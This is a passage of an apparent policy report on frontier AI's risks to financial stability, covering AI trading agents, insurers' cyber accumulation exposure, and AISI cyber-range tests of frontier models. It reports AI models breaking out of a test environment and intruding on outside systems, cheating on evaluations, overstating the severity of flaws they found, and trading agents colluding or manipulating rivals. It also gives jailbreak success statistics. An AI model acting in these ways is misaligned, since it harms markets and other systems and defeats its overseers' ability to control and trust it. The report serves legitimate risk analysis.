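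There is also some evidence that crowding could limit itself. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. In their mathematical model, weaker agents choose the popular side with probability ½ + ε, and stronger agents avoid it with probability q. If the stronger agents all follow this rule, their advantage disappears once their share of the players reaches

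f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

If weaker agents choose the popular side 60% of the time and stronger agents avoid it 80% of the time, the threshold share of stronger agents is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Above that share, so many stronger agents avoid the popular side that the other side becomes more crowded.

In a trial with 11 agents, a single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small advantage over the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three copies, and six copies did worse than Flash-Lite. Giving each agent a private random number, which it could have used to act differently from its copies, did not restore the advantage. The trial was small, but if a popular model loses money because it is popular, firms have a reason to choose another. This would protect markets only if the losses appeared in ordinary times, before everyone needed to sell at once.

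### Collusion and manipulation

Trading programs might also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. A Wharton School study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated AI programs that traded with one another. 凤凰网 reports that the programs could gradually learn to manipulate prices by responding to each other's trades, without communicating. This can happen if a program learns by trial and error that holding back is more profitable, because aggressive trading provokes the others to do the same and wipes out everyone's profit. Regulators would find such conduct hard to prosecute because it involves no agreement.

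*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes another program that learned to manipulate a rival trader that followed market sentiment. The program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network, and the manipulation raised its profit by about 50%. Collusion and manipulation mainly transfer money between investors, so they threaten market fairness more directly than stability. They could still worsen a crisis if they left prices far from true values or drove away honest traders.

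The survey found no study that had measured herding in live trading by AI agents. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, no experiment has tested whether agents act more alike under stress either. The Bank of England, the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank are studying the question in the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which compares language models acting as portfolio managers with simple rule-based managers in a simulated market. The project was still under way in June.

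### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In a speech that month, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need new safeguards to restrict or halt all trading when AI models malfunction and prices collapse. These would be similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, or kill switches, which cut off a trading program. She also said that rules built around human decisions might no longer be sufficient. Seers (2026) described this as a change after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough.

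Many exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to use them more often and in more markets. A pause would help in the bond example if it gave the company time to disprove the report. It would help less if the agents returned to the same false information, as they did in every round of Ross and colleagues' simulation.

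Another weakness of a kill switch for faulty models is that there might be no faulty model to switch off. According to the Bank's analysis, agents could cause a crisis while working as intended. An authority would then have to stop sound programs as well, including those that were buying.

Adrian (2026), of the IMF, notes that such tools may work less well in private markets and in those where firms trade directly with one another. Many bonds trade this way, with no central exchange that could call a halt. Pausing deposit withdrawals is harder still, because a bank that does so is likely to confirm its customers' fears. For deposits, faster emergency lending by central banks looks more promising than a pause. Cecchetti and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI to manage such lending when decisions are needed faster than people can make them.

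### Lending to AI companies

The financial system is also exposed to AI as an investment. In April 2026 the Bank of England judged that large technology companies had so far funded most AI infrastructure from their own cash flow and share issues, but that borrowing was rising fast. By November, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the "hyperscalers", which run the largest cloud data centres, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued worldwide by borrowers with good credit ratings. Including other AI-related borrowers would raise that share considerably.

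Borrowing spreads losses to lenders, who may have debts of their own. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion to build a data centre that an AI company has agreed to rent. A private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies, provides $600 million, part of which it has borrowed from a bank. An insurer buys $300 million of the developer's bonds for their long, steady income, and a bond fund buys the remaining $100 million. If the AI company abandons the lease, the credit fund, the bank, the insurer and the bond fund may all lose money. The bond fund's investors may then ask for their money back, which forces it to sell the bonds of unrelated companies.

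Some AI companies also finance one another in return for commitments of future revenue. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that promises to spend the money on its chips. The chipmaker reports strong sales and the developer appears well funded, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank warns that such circular arrangements make it hard to see where risks are concentrated and who would bear the losses. The $305 billion figure measures how much the largest companies borrow, but not who holds their debt.

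The financial system had a mild test in November 2026, when shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections as investors reconsidered the scale, pace and cost of AI investment. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, investment funds that use borrowed money to magnify daily returns had to sell as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Lenders also demanded much higher interest from some weaker AI-related borrowers, though not from most companies with good credit ratings.

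The damage to other markets was limited in each case. This is some evidence that the system can absorb a moderate fall, but the Bank fears a larger one would force global investors to sell other assets, including government bonds. Households and businesses could suffer too, because AI investment has supported economic growth and a sudden stop would remove that support.

### Falling valuations and harmful systems

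A fall in AI valuations is a different risk from harm done by AI systems. Investors can lose heavily on technology that works perfectly if companies build too many data centres or competition drives prices down. An AI agent can also help criminals break into a bank while its developer's shares are rising. The two risks partly offset each other, because disappointing progress in AI would hurt investors but leave attackers with weaker tools than they would otherwise have. An authority that added the two worst cases together would therefore exaggerate the total risk.

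Authorities nevertheless have good reasons to assess these risks together. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and the FSB's chair, raised concerns about concentrated AI investment and the ability of models to exploit software flaws, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. In November he warned that AI investment could threaten stability if returns disappointed or the public lost trust in the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*). A serious incident involving AI could therefore disrupt banks and depress AI companies' shares at the same time.

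Some companies that supply the financial system also borrow from it. Banks depend on the hyperscalers for computing, and investors hold the hyperscalers' bonds. If a smaller AI supplier ran out of money, its lenders would take losses at the same time as its customers lost a service. Cheap open-weight models, which the Bank expects will help attackers, could also take business from companies that borrowed heavily to build expensive models.

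A bank's capital, the part of its funding that it does not have to repay, can absorb both losses on loans to data centres and the cost of a cyberattack, but losses from one leave less to cover the other. Cecchetti and colleagues consider it most urgent to adjust capital and liquidity requirements to the effects of AI. The Bank of England has completed a general review of capital rules that will lower requirements for major UK banks by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets in normal times. It judged that the banks would remain resilient, but that cutting requirements much further would put financial stability at risk.

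## How insurers are exposed to frontier AI

Insurers depend on the same software as banks and own many of the same investments, but they also insure other companies against cyberattacks. A single AI-assisted attack could therefore disrupt an insurer's own systems, lead to claims on its cyber policies, and reduce the value of its investments. Separately, customers may claim for mistakes made by AI systems under policies written without AI in mind.

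### Which losses could spread

An insurer whose computers fail cannot sell policies or pay claims. Insurers also hold a lot of personal data, which attracts criminals. In a survey for the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' (IAIS) *Global Insurance Market Report 2025* (2025), supervisors ranked cyberattacks on insurers third among 50 risks. The harm usually stays with the firm and its customers, because most people can wait a week for an insurance payment more easily than they can go a week without a bank account. Customers also cannot start a run on a car insurer. Life insurers are more vulnerable to runs because many of their customers can cash in policies early. Such payments came to $487.6 billion in the United States in 2025, according to the *Macroprudential Risk Dashboard* (2026) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators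 coordinate. A long outage at many insurers could become systemic, partly because banks rarely lend against an uninsured house.

Cyber policies are the most obvious way for one attack to hurt many insurers, but the cyber insurance market is small. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that global premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Cyber accounts for only about 1% of US premiums, according to the rating agency Fitch's *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026).

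Natural disasters cost insurers in the United States roughly $100 billion in 2025, yet property and casualty insurers had their best underwriting result in over two decades and ended the year with a surplus of $1.27 trillion. A $30 billion cyber loss, equal to about two years of global cyber insurance premiums, would probably ruin some insurers without endangering the sector. But insurers had priced in large natural disasters, and they have never had to pay for a cyber catastrophe.

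Claims for AI errors could be larger than those on cyber insurance, because they may fall on liability, property and other policies that bring in far more premium. They could become systemic if many companies relied on the same faulty model, but nobody has a good estimate of how large they could be.

Investment losses are probably the most likely way for AI to hurt many insurers at once. US insurers held $5.7 trillion of bonds and $1.3 trillion of shares at the end of 2025. The NAIC figures imply that property and casualty insurers, which also sell cyber policies, own about $1 trillion of the shares. If a collapse in AI valuations reduced the value of all those shares by 30%, these insurers would lose about $300 billion, nearly a quarter of their surplus. Some insurers also lend to data centres through bonds and private credit funds.

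Insurers are less likely than banks to have to sell assets in a panic. In the regulators' most severe stress scenario, corporate bond sales by 26 large life insurers equalled only 3.1% of an average day's trading. But the exercise did not specifically model a fall in AI investments, and the IAIS found in 2025 that few insurers or supervisors were considering how AI might affect the value of insurers' assets.

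### Accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is an insurer's risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. An insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year, expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 a year, so the insurer can plan for them.

If a flaw in a common program let attackers into 15% of the policyholders in the same week, the insurer would face 1,500 claims totaling $1.5 billion, as much as it normally pays in 15 years. In 2025, claims took up 53% of premiums in the US cyber market, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). At that ratio, the invented insurer would collect about $189 million a year, so the claims from the flaw would equal almost eight years of premiums.

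Selling more policies does not protect an insurer from a flaw that affects many of them at once. If an insurer had 100,000 policies and claims were independent, the number of claims would vary by a smaller percentage from year to year. But a flaw that affected 15% of those policies would cost $15 billion.

Insurers can limit such losses by capping the payment on each policy, excluding some events, or buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In a "quota share", the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and claims. In "excess of loss" cover, it pays only for losses above an agreed amount, usually up to a maximum. The table shows how each method would work for the invented $1.5 billion event.

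| Protection | The insurer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | nothing |
| Limit of $500,000 per policy | $750 million | policyholders, $750 million |
| Quota share of 44% | $840 million | reinsurers, $660 million |
| Excess of loss: $1 billion of cover above the first $200 million | $500 million | reinsurers, $1 billion |
| Exclusion of widespread attacks | nothing | policyholders, $1.5 billion |

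The 44% is the average share of cyber premiums that primary insurers passed to reinsurers in 2024, according to *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets* (Jain, 2025). If ten insurers like the invented one bought the same excess-of-loss cover from one reinsurer, and the flaw reached the customers of all ten, the reinsurer would owe $10 billion. If it could not pay, the insurers would have to bear losses they thought they had passed on. *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, by the rating agency S&P, describes reinsurers as the main absorbers of cyber accumulation and notes that they pass only a limited part of the risk on to other reinsurers. A cyber catastrophe would be most likely to spread from one insurer to another through reinsurers.

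### Modelling an event that has not happened

Insurers cannot estimate such an event simply by averaging past claims, so they build scenarios. A typical calculation runs as follows:

1. Modellers choose an event, such as a three-day outage at a large cloud company.
2. They estimate which policyholders depend on that company, using questionnaires and scans of the policyholders' systems. Where these reveal too little, they fall back on the company's market share.
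3. They estimate each policyholder's loss, such as lost sales and the cost of restoring data.
4. They apply the limits and exclusions in the policies, then subtract what reinsurers would pay.
5. They give the event a yearly probability and simulate thousands of years, together with other events, to see how much the insurer could lose in a very bad one.

The 15% in the invented case might come from a cloud company with a 30% market share and an outage that affects half its customers. But the share of an insurer's policyholders who use that cloud company can differ from its market share. If the insurer specialises in young technology firms, 60% of which use the cloud company, the same outage would produce 3,000 claims.

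The probability is even harder to estimate, and it strongly affects how much capital an insurer must hold. European rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If modellers expect the $1.5 billion event once in 250 years, it adds little to the requirement. If AI raises the chance to once in 100 years, the average yearly cost rises only from $6 million to $15 million, but the insurer must hold capital or buy reinsurance for nearly the whole event. An insurer could not tell from ten years of claims which estimate was right, because it would probably see no such event in either case. The chance of seeing none is 96% if the event happens once in 250 years and 90% if it happens once in 100.

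Past claims are still useful for pricing ordinary losses. In June, US state regulators heard about a study of about 10,400 claims over five years. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), the average incident in 2024 cost smaller companies about $203,000 and large ones about $5 million. But these claims date from a time when attacking many companies usually took many skilled people.

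Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies using two commercial AI products, Claude Code and GPT-4.1. *When machines attack*, a BIS paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), describes how the attacker used AI to analyse data from hundreds of servers, which would normally have taken a team. If one person can do a team's work, attacks that used to come one after another may happen at the same time. The case is also mildly reassuring for insurers, because standard measures such as patching could have dealt with many of the weaknesses, and an insurer can require those measures before it sells a policy.

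Richard Ford of the modelling company CyberCube thinks AI makes accumulation the main problem for cyber insurers, more than the number of separate attacks (Ford (2026), *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*). CyberCube sells models of accumulation, but his argument is consistent with what the ESRB and IMF staff say about shared software.

US cyber insurance prices fell for 13 quarters in a row before stabilising in the third quarter of 2026, according to S&P research reported in *Cyber Insurance Prices Stabilize (for the Most Part)* (Howard, 2026). Prices were still falling sharply in Europe. S&P expects global premiums to stay about level in 2026 and grow by no more than 5% in 2027.

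Insurers can partly defend the lower prices. S&P Global Ratings points to better security at policyholders, faster detection of attacks and insurers' refusal to keep unprofitable customers. It also says competition has led some insurers to cover business lost when a customer's supplier suffers a cyber incident. This makes policies more useful but increases accumulation, because thousands of customers may share a supplier. A few profitable years do not show that insurers charge enough to cover a catastrophe, because none has occurred yet.

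### Unintended cover for AI errors

Suppose an accountant uses an AI tool that miscalculates the taxes of 200 clients, who then sue. The accountant's liability policy covers professional mistakes and contains no wording about AI. The insurer may have to pay, even though it didn't consider the tool when it set the premium. Insurers call this "silent" cover. If thousands of accountants use the same tool, one error can lead to claims on all their policies, even without an attacker. The IAIS warned in 2025 that decisions by a few widely used models could lead to numerous claims from companies in different industries.

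The claims might also fall on several kinds of policy. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four cases: a payment fraud using a faked voice or video, an AI-related data breach, a faulty AI output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI supplier. Each would involve different policies, but AXA XL and S-RM did not specify which (Hinton (2026), *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). CyberCube drew up a grid of six kinds of AI event and eleven kinds of policy but left insurers to fill in all 66 squares (Hinton (2026), *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*), which they need to do to know how much they could lose.

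Claims records are of little help in measuring insurers' exposure to AI. Businesses surveyed by the insurer Allianz rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but AI is not among the top 20 causes of claims in Allianz's data. Allianz thinks many AI losses are hidden among cyber, product liability and other claims because most insurers have no way to track them (Hinton (2026), *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). That is plausible, but AI's absence from the top 20 could also mean that it has caused few large losses so far.

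Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks, which could trigger ordinary property and liability policies. They responded by excluding cyber losses from those policies or charging extra to cover them, and the IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report* (2026) reports good progress. AI will be harder to separate out because companies use it in many ordinary tasks. An exclusion for "any loss involving AI" might eventually remove most of a liability policy's coverage.

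Some insurers exclude AI losses, but most have not declared a position, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings*. It reports on a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND examined policy documents that insurers had filed with US states. The consultant Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risks, says that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in (Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Both can be right if exclusions are spreading from a low base. RAND's method may also miss some exclusions, because US insurers do not have to file every commercial policy with the states. Neither source establishes what share of policies now exclude AI.

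### Who pays when insurers withdraw cover

An exclusion does not reduce the damage from an attack. In the invented example, 1,500 companies would each have to cover $1 million of losses themselves. If a fifth of them then defaulted on bank loans averaging $2 million, their banks could lose up to $600 million. Governments would also come under pressure to help, especially if the victims included hospitals or power companies.

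However, suppose the insurer has $1 billion of capital and no reinsurance. If it covers the whole event, it fails, the other 8,500 policyholders lose their cover, and its home and car insurance customers might too. An exclusion protects all of them and stops the insurer from promising payouts it could not make.

But the insurer could survive by limiting each policy to $500,000. It would then pay $750 million in total and cover half of each victim's loss. Limits therefore seem better than complete exclusions when insurers can estimate the number of victims, though an exclusion is easier to justify when they can't.

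Exclusions can also fail to protect the insurer. Many cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks, but someone has to prove who was responsible. When the IAIS asked whether insurers could identify such attacks, equal numbers of jurisdictions reported full, partial and no ability to do so, and some noted that courts had not yet tested the exclusions. AI agents may add to this uncertainty. According to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. Policy wording about criminals and hostile governments may not apply to such a case.

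Companies already bear most cyber losses themselves, so the transfer of risk is smaller for the economy as a whole than it sounds. Munich Re estimates that cyber risk costs the economy between $1 trillion and $9.5 trillion a year. That range is too wide to be very useful, but even its lower end is more than 60 times global cyber premiums.

If insurers withdrew cover, customers might also go without the security improvements that cyber insurers require and the specialists they send when an attack happens. Gregory Allen of the American think tank CSIS is also concerned that insurers' retreat will slow the adoption of AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), he proposes four policy interventions to help build a market for AI insurance.

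### Public backstops

Governments could instead promise to pay part of the largest losses. The United States and Britain already do something like this for terrorism. For a cyber catastrophe, insurers might pay the first $20 billion and the government 80% of anything above that. If insured losses reached $60 billion, insurers would pay $28 billion and the government $32 billion. The government could later recover its share through a levy on premiums.

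In a study with the London School of Economics, the reinsurer Swiss Re argues for sharing the risk. The study classes "extreme cyber accumulation" among the systemic risks that by definition exceed what the private sector can carry (Hinton (2026), *Swiss Re*). Reinsurers would benefit from a cap on their losses, so governments should not accept this claim without checking it.

Insurers can pass risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Cyber bonds made up only 1.3% of that market in mid-2026, and the only one issued that year by then was a $35 million Hannover Re bond covering cloud outages. S&P Global Ratings attributes the low volume mainly to plentiful, cheap reinsurance, which leaves insurers little reason to issue bonds, so the low volume does not necessarily mean that investors are unwilling to take the risk. Private capital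 therefore seems adequate for moderate cyber losses, but its capacity for extreme ones is unknown.

A government backstop could make matters worse if it charged insurers too little, because they might sell more cover for shared software than they could otherwise afford, and their customers might spend less on security. Terrorism schemes are generally triggered when officials decide that an attack was terrorism, but nobody may know for months who was behind an AI-assisted attack. A backstop triggered by the total insured loss would take effect sooner and would also cover accidents.

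### What insurance supervisors have assessed

The IAIS, which has done the broadest work, judged in its 2025 report that cyber insurance would pose only a limited risk to financial stability as long as the market stayed small and insurers kept reducing unintended cover. It also admitted significant gaps in the data on unintended cover, the part most likely to surprise insurers. It asked 46 jurisdictions whether they monitored trends in cyber insurance prices and coverage; 20 did not, and only ten did so fully. Insurers were monitoring and reporting their exposure to AI liability in just 15 jurisdictions.

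In July 2026 the IAIS warned that cyberattacks, driven by political conflict and advances in AI, could cause losses on cyber, property and liability policies at the same time. It recognised that frontier models threaten insurers both as victims and as sellers of cover. But it did not estimate the possible losses, and left the accumulation of AI liabilities to a report planned for December.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) raised its rating of digitalisation and cyber risk to high the same month, citing frontier AI, political tensions and insurers' exposure through cyber policies. It kept its overall rating for the sector at medium, according to GRC Report's *Cyber Risk Emerges as Outlier in EIOPA's Latest Risk Assessment*. On 31 July, EIOPA and the EU's banking and markets authorities issued the *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which described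 how AI tools could create systemic risk by attacking shared infrastructure and single points of failure. In announcing it, EIOPA (2026) said the three authorities wanted consistent, risk-based supervision across the financial sector.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, has expected them since 2017 to manage both the cyber risks they intend to cover and those they cover by accident. In its 2022 stress test, it asked general insurers to estimate their losses in several cyber scenarios. The authority therefore understood early that one cyber event could cause losses on many policies at once. But the 2017 expectations and the 2022 test both predate models that could build attacks largely on their own, so they don't show how much frontier AI has added to that risk.

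In a draft dashboard from August 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators, placed AI and cyber risk under heightened monitoring but rated the risk to insurers' capital as low. According to NAIC minutes, its cybersecurity group was still arranging meetings that month to hear about frontier models. The Treasury had called in the heads of the large banks four months earlier.

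Assessments of banking are more developed than those of insurance. The ESRB has traced how an attack could spread from software to payments and public confidence, and the ECB gave banks a deadline for action plans. Insurance supervisors have named the main dangers but have not published a comparable account of how a cyber catastrophe would move from insurers to reinsurers and back to policyholders and their banks.

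By the usual measures, insurers matter less to the financial system than banks do. When the IAIS compared large insurers with large banks, the banks accounted for about 80% of the combined systemic risk score. But that score reflects features such as size and financial connections, so it would not show whether thousands of policies depend on one cloud company.

Unlike bank supervisors, insurers have to price shared failures, so their models assign probabilities to events for which the ESRB gave none. Those probabilities are uncertain, but supervisors could collect them, compare them across insurers and ask why they differ.

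## What tests of AI models tell financial authorities

Central banks rarely test frontier models themselves. Testers need a model with its safeguards switched off, a secure place to run it and staff who know how to break into networks. Most financial authorities lack at least one of these, so they rely on AI developers and government institutes.

The most influential of these institutes is Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, which the government set up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI work with AISI voluntarily, so it could lose access to a model if a company stopped cooperating.

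AISI published its first tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues reproduced AISI's graphs in their BIS paper, and the ESRB put one of AISI's figures in an appendix. Crisanto and colleagues cited the same work in September. All three papers depend on AISI for test results, so the results they report are not three separate pieces of evidence.

The ESRB calls these tests "official benchmarks", although AISI has no formal role in the European Union. The European Commission plans to be able to test models' cyber abilities itself in 2027, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

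### Single tasks and simulated networks

AISI's simplest tests are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a flaw that testers planted in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Aldasoro and colleagues describe a set of 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, the pass rate was 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

An attack on a company requires many such skills in the right order. AISI tests whether models can combine them on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. A human expert would take about 14 to 20 hours to complete them all.

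Scores on a range can rise suddenly because small improvements at each step compound. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry completes all 32 steps in only 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 52%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a power plant that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, because two equally good versions would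 differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

The ESRB makes the progress look faster than it was by comparing the newest models' best attempts, which completed all 32 steps, with the average for models from late 2025, which was 34% of the steps. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 69% on average, about twice as much as the older models, which is still a large gain for a few months.

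### Benchmarks built on real vulnerabilities

Other benchmarks use flaws from real software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 cases, the model receives evidence of a vulnerability and has to build a working exploit. Crisanto and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in only 15.

Mythos Preview therefore failed in about five cases out of six, but an attacker can try many flaws and use whichever work. If the same success rate applied to the almost 20 critical flaws that the US database gained each day in spring 2026, the model could produce about three working exploits a day. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the cases in ExploitGym may not be typical of new flaws.

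These spring results are now out of date. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a different benchmark from ExploitGym, so the two results don't show that success rates have risen from 17% to 100%.

An outside evaluator, Irregular, reports more modest results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model had to find unknown flaws and use them to reach a set goal. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any task at the highest level, "Elite". Both did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels only roughly match how difficult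 the tasks are for a model.

AISI also let models look for flaws in its own live systems. In July it reported that several models had found and exploited critical flaws that nobody had noticed before, and that the best had combined more than one flaw to reach data they had no permission to see. But when an experienced engineer checked what the models had found by reading source code, many of the problems were less serious than the models had suggested, or impossible to exploit in practice. When a developer announces how many serious flaws its model has found, financial authorities should therefore bear in mind that the number may be too high.

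### The results of December 2026

The strongest test evidence so far comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, which was a small, weakly defended network, and it does not include a planted route for the attacker as The Last Ones did.

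AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

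GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is likely at least 78%. A model with a lower rate would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether OpenAI is ahead of them.

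AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level. A model qualifies if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The rating describes what a model can do to a target and does not include a separate test for harm to the financial system.

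The British authorities took the results seriously. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

### How fast capabilities grow and spread

AISI measures growth by a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If this continued, after t months the horizon would be

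h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t/4.7)

which means almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's estimate three months earlier had been a doubling every eight months, or not quite threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

Crisanto and colleagues link this estimate to attacks taking less time, but a longer horizon means models can do harder tasks, not necessarily faster. Zero Energy provides more direct evidence on speed, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time.

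The estimate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens for the 4.7-month estimate, but allowed 100 million on The Last Ones. It has since found that raising the limit changes both the models' measured ability and how fast the best ones appear to improve. The 4.7-month estimate is good evidence of rapid growth but a poor basis for a precise forecast.

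Financial authorities also need to know when attackers will get such a model without safeguards. In July AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. With that lag, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. The ECB's deadline for banks' action plans was 31 October, towards the end of that period, when banks would ideally have finished much of the work. An equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would follow between March and June 2027.

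AISI warned, however, that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint test with its American counterpart, also published in July, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models. Authorities can use the lag to plan, but banks would be unwise to leave repairs until it is almost over.

### What a high score means for a bank

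Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. This is probably the most important difference from a large bank, where an attacker's speed would matter more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on the range, but the faster GPT-6.2 Astra would be far more dangerous to a bank whose security team has, say, a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. At its median time of 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra would finish unnoticed about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours, would do so about 20% of the time, and an attack as fast as its best run would finish unnoticed 57% of the time.

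The 10% figure is invented, and a model might work more slowly to avoid detection. AISI's test cannot show how well the models avoid detection, whether they could keep their access once defenders reacted, or how much damage they could do on a live network.

Network size matters too, though its effect is less clear. According to Thesis9, Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A large bank offers an attacker more ways in, but also much more to search through before finding anything valuable.

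A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started with more access to internal systems than they should have had. The results therefore apply best to a bank whose systems an intruder has already entered, perhaps through a careless employee or a supplier. They do not measure how hard it is to break in. AISI plans to test breaking in and attacking from inside separately in the next version.

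The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and this made the test harder. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the range required. However, AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a model may sometimes pass a test without the skill being tested.

The safeguards that AISI switched off do hinder ordinary criminals. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one answer. But one answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

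Attackers were already using public models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Crisanto and colleagues report that the share of these accounts that Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. These figures cover only users Anthropic caught, and nobody can ban people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

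The median cost of $168 would put off few attackers, but it does not include the work of choosing a target, getting in, staying hidden and turning access into money.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached outside systems during a test. Crisanto and colleagues regard this as preliminary evidence that abilities measured under controlled conditions can carry over to real systems.

### The charge of exaggeration

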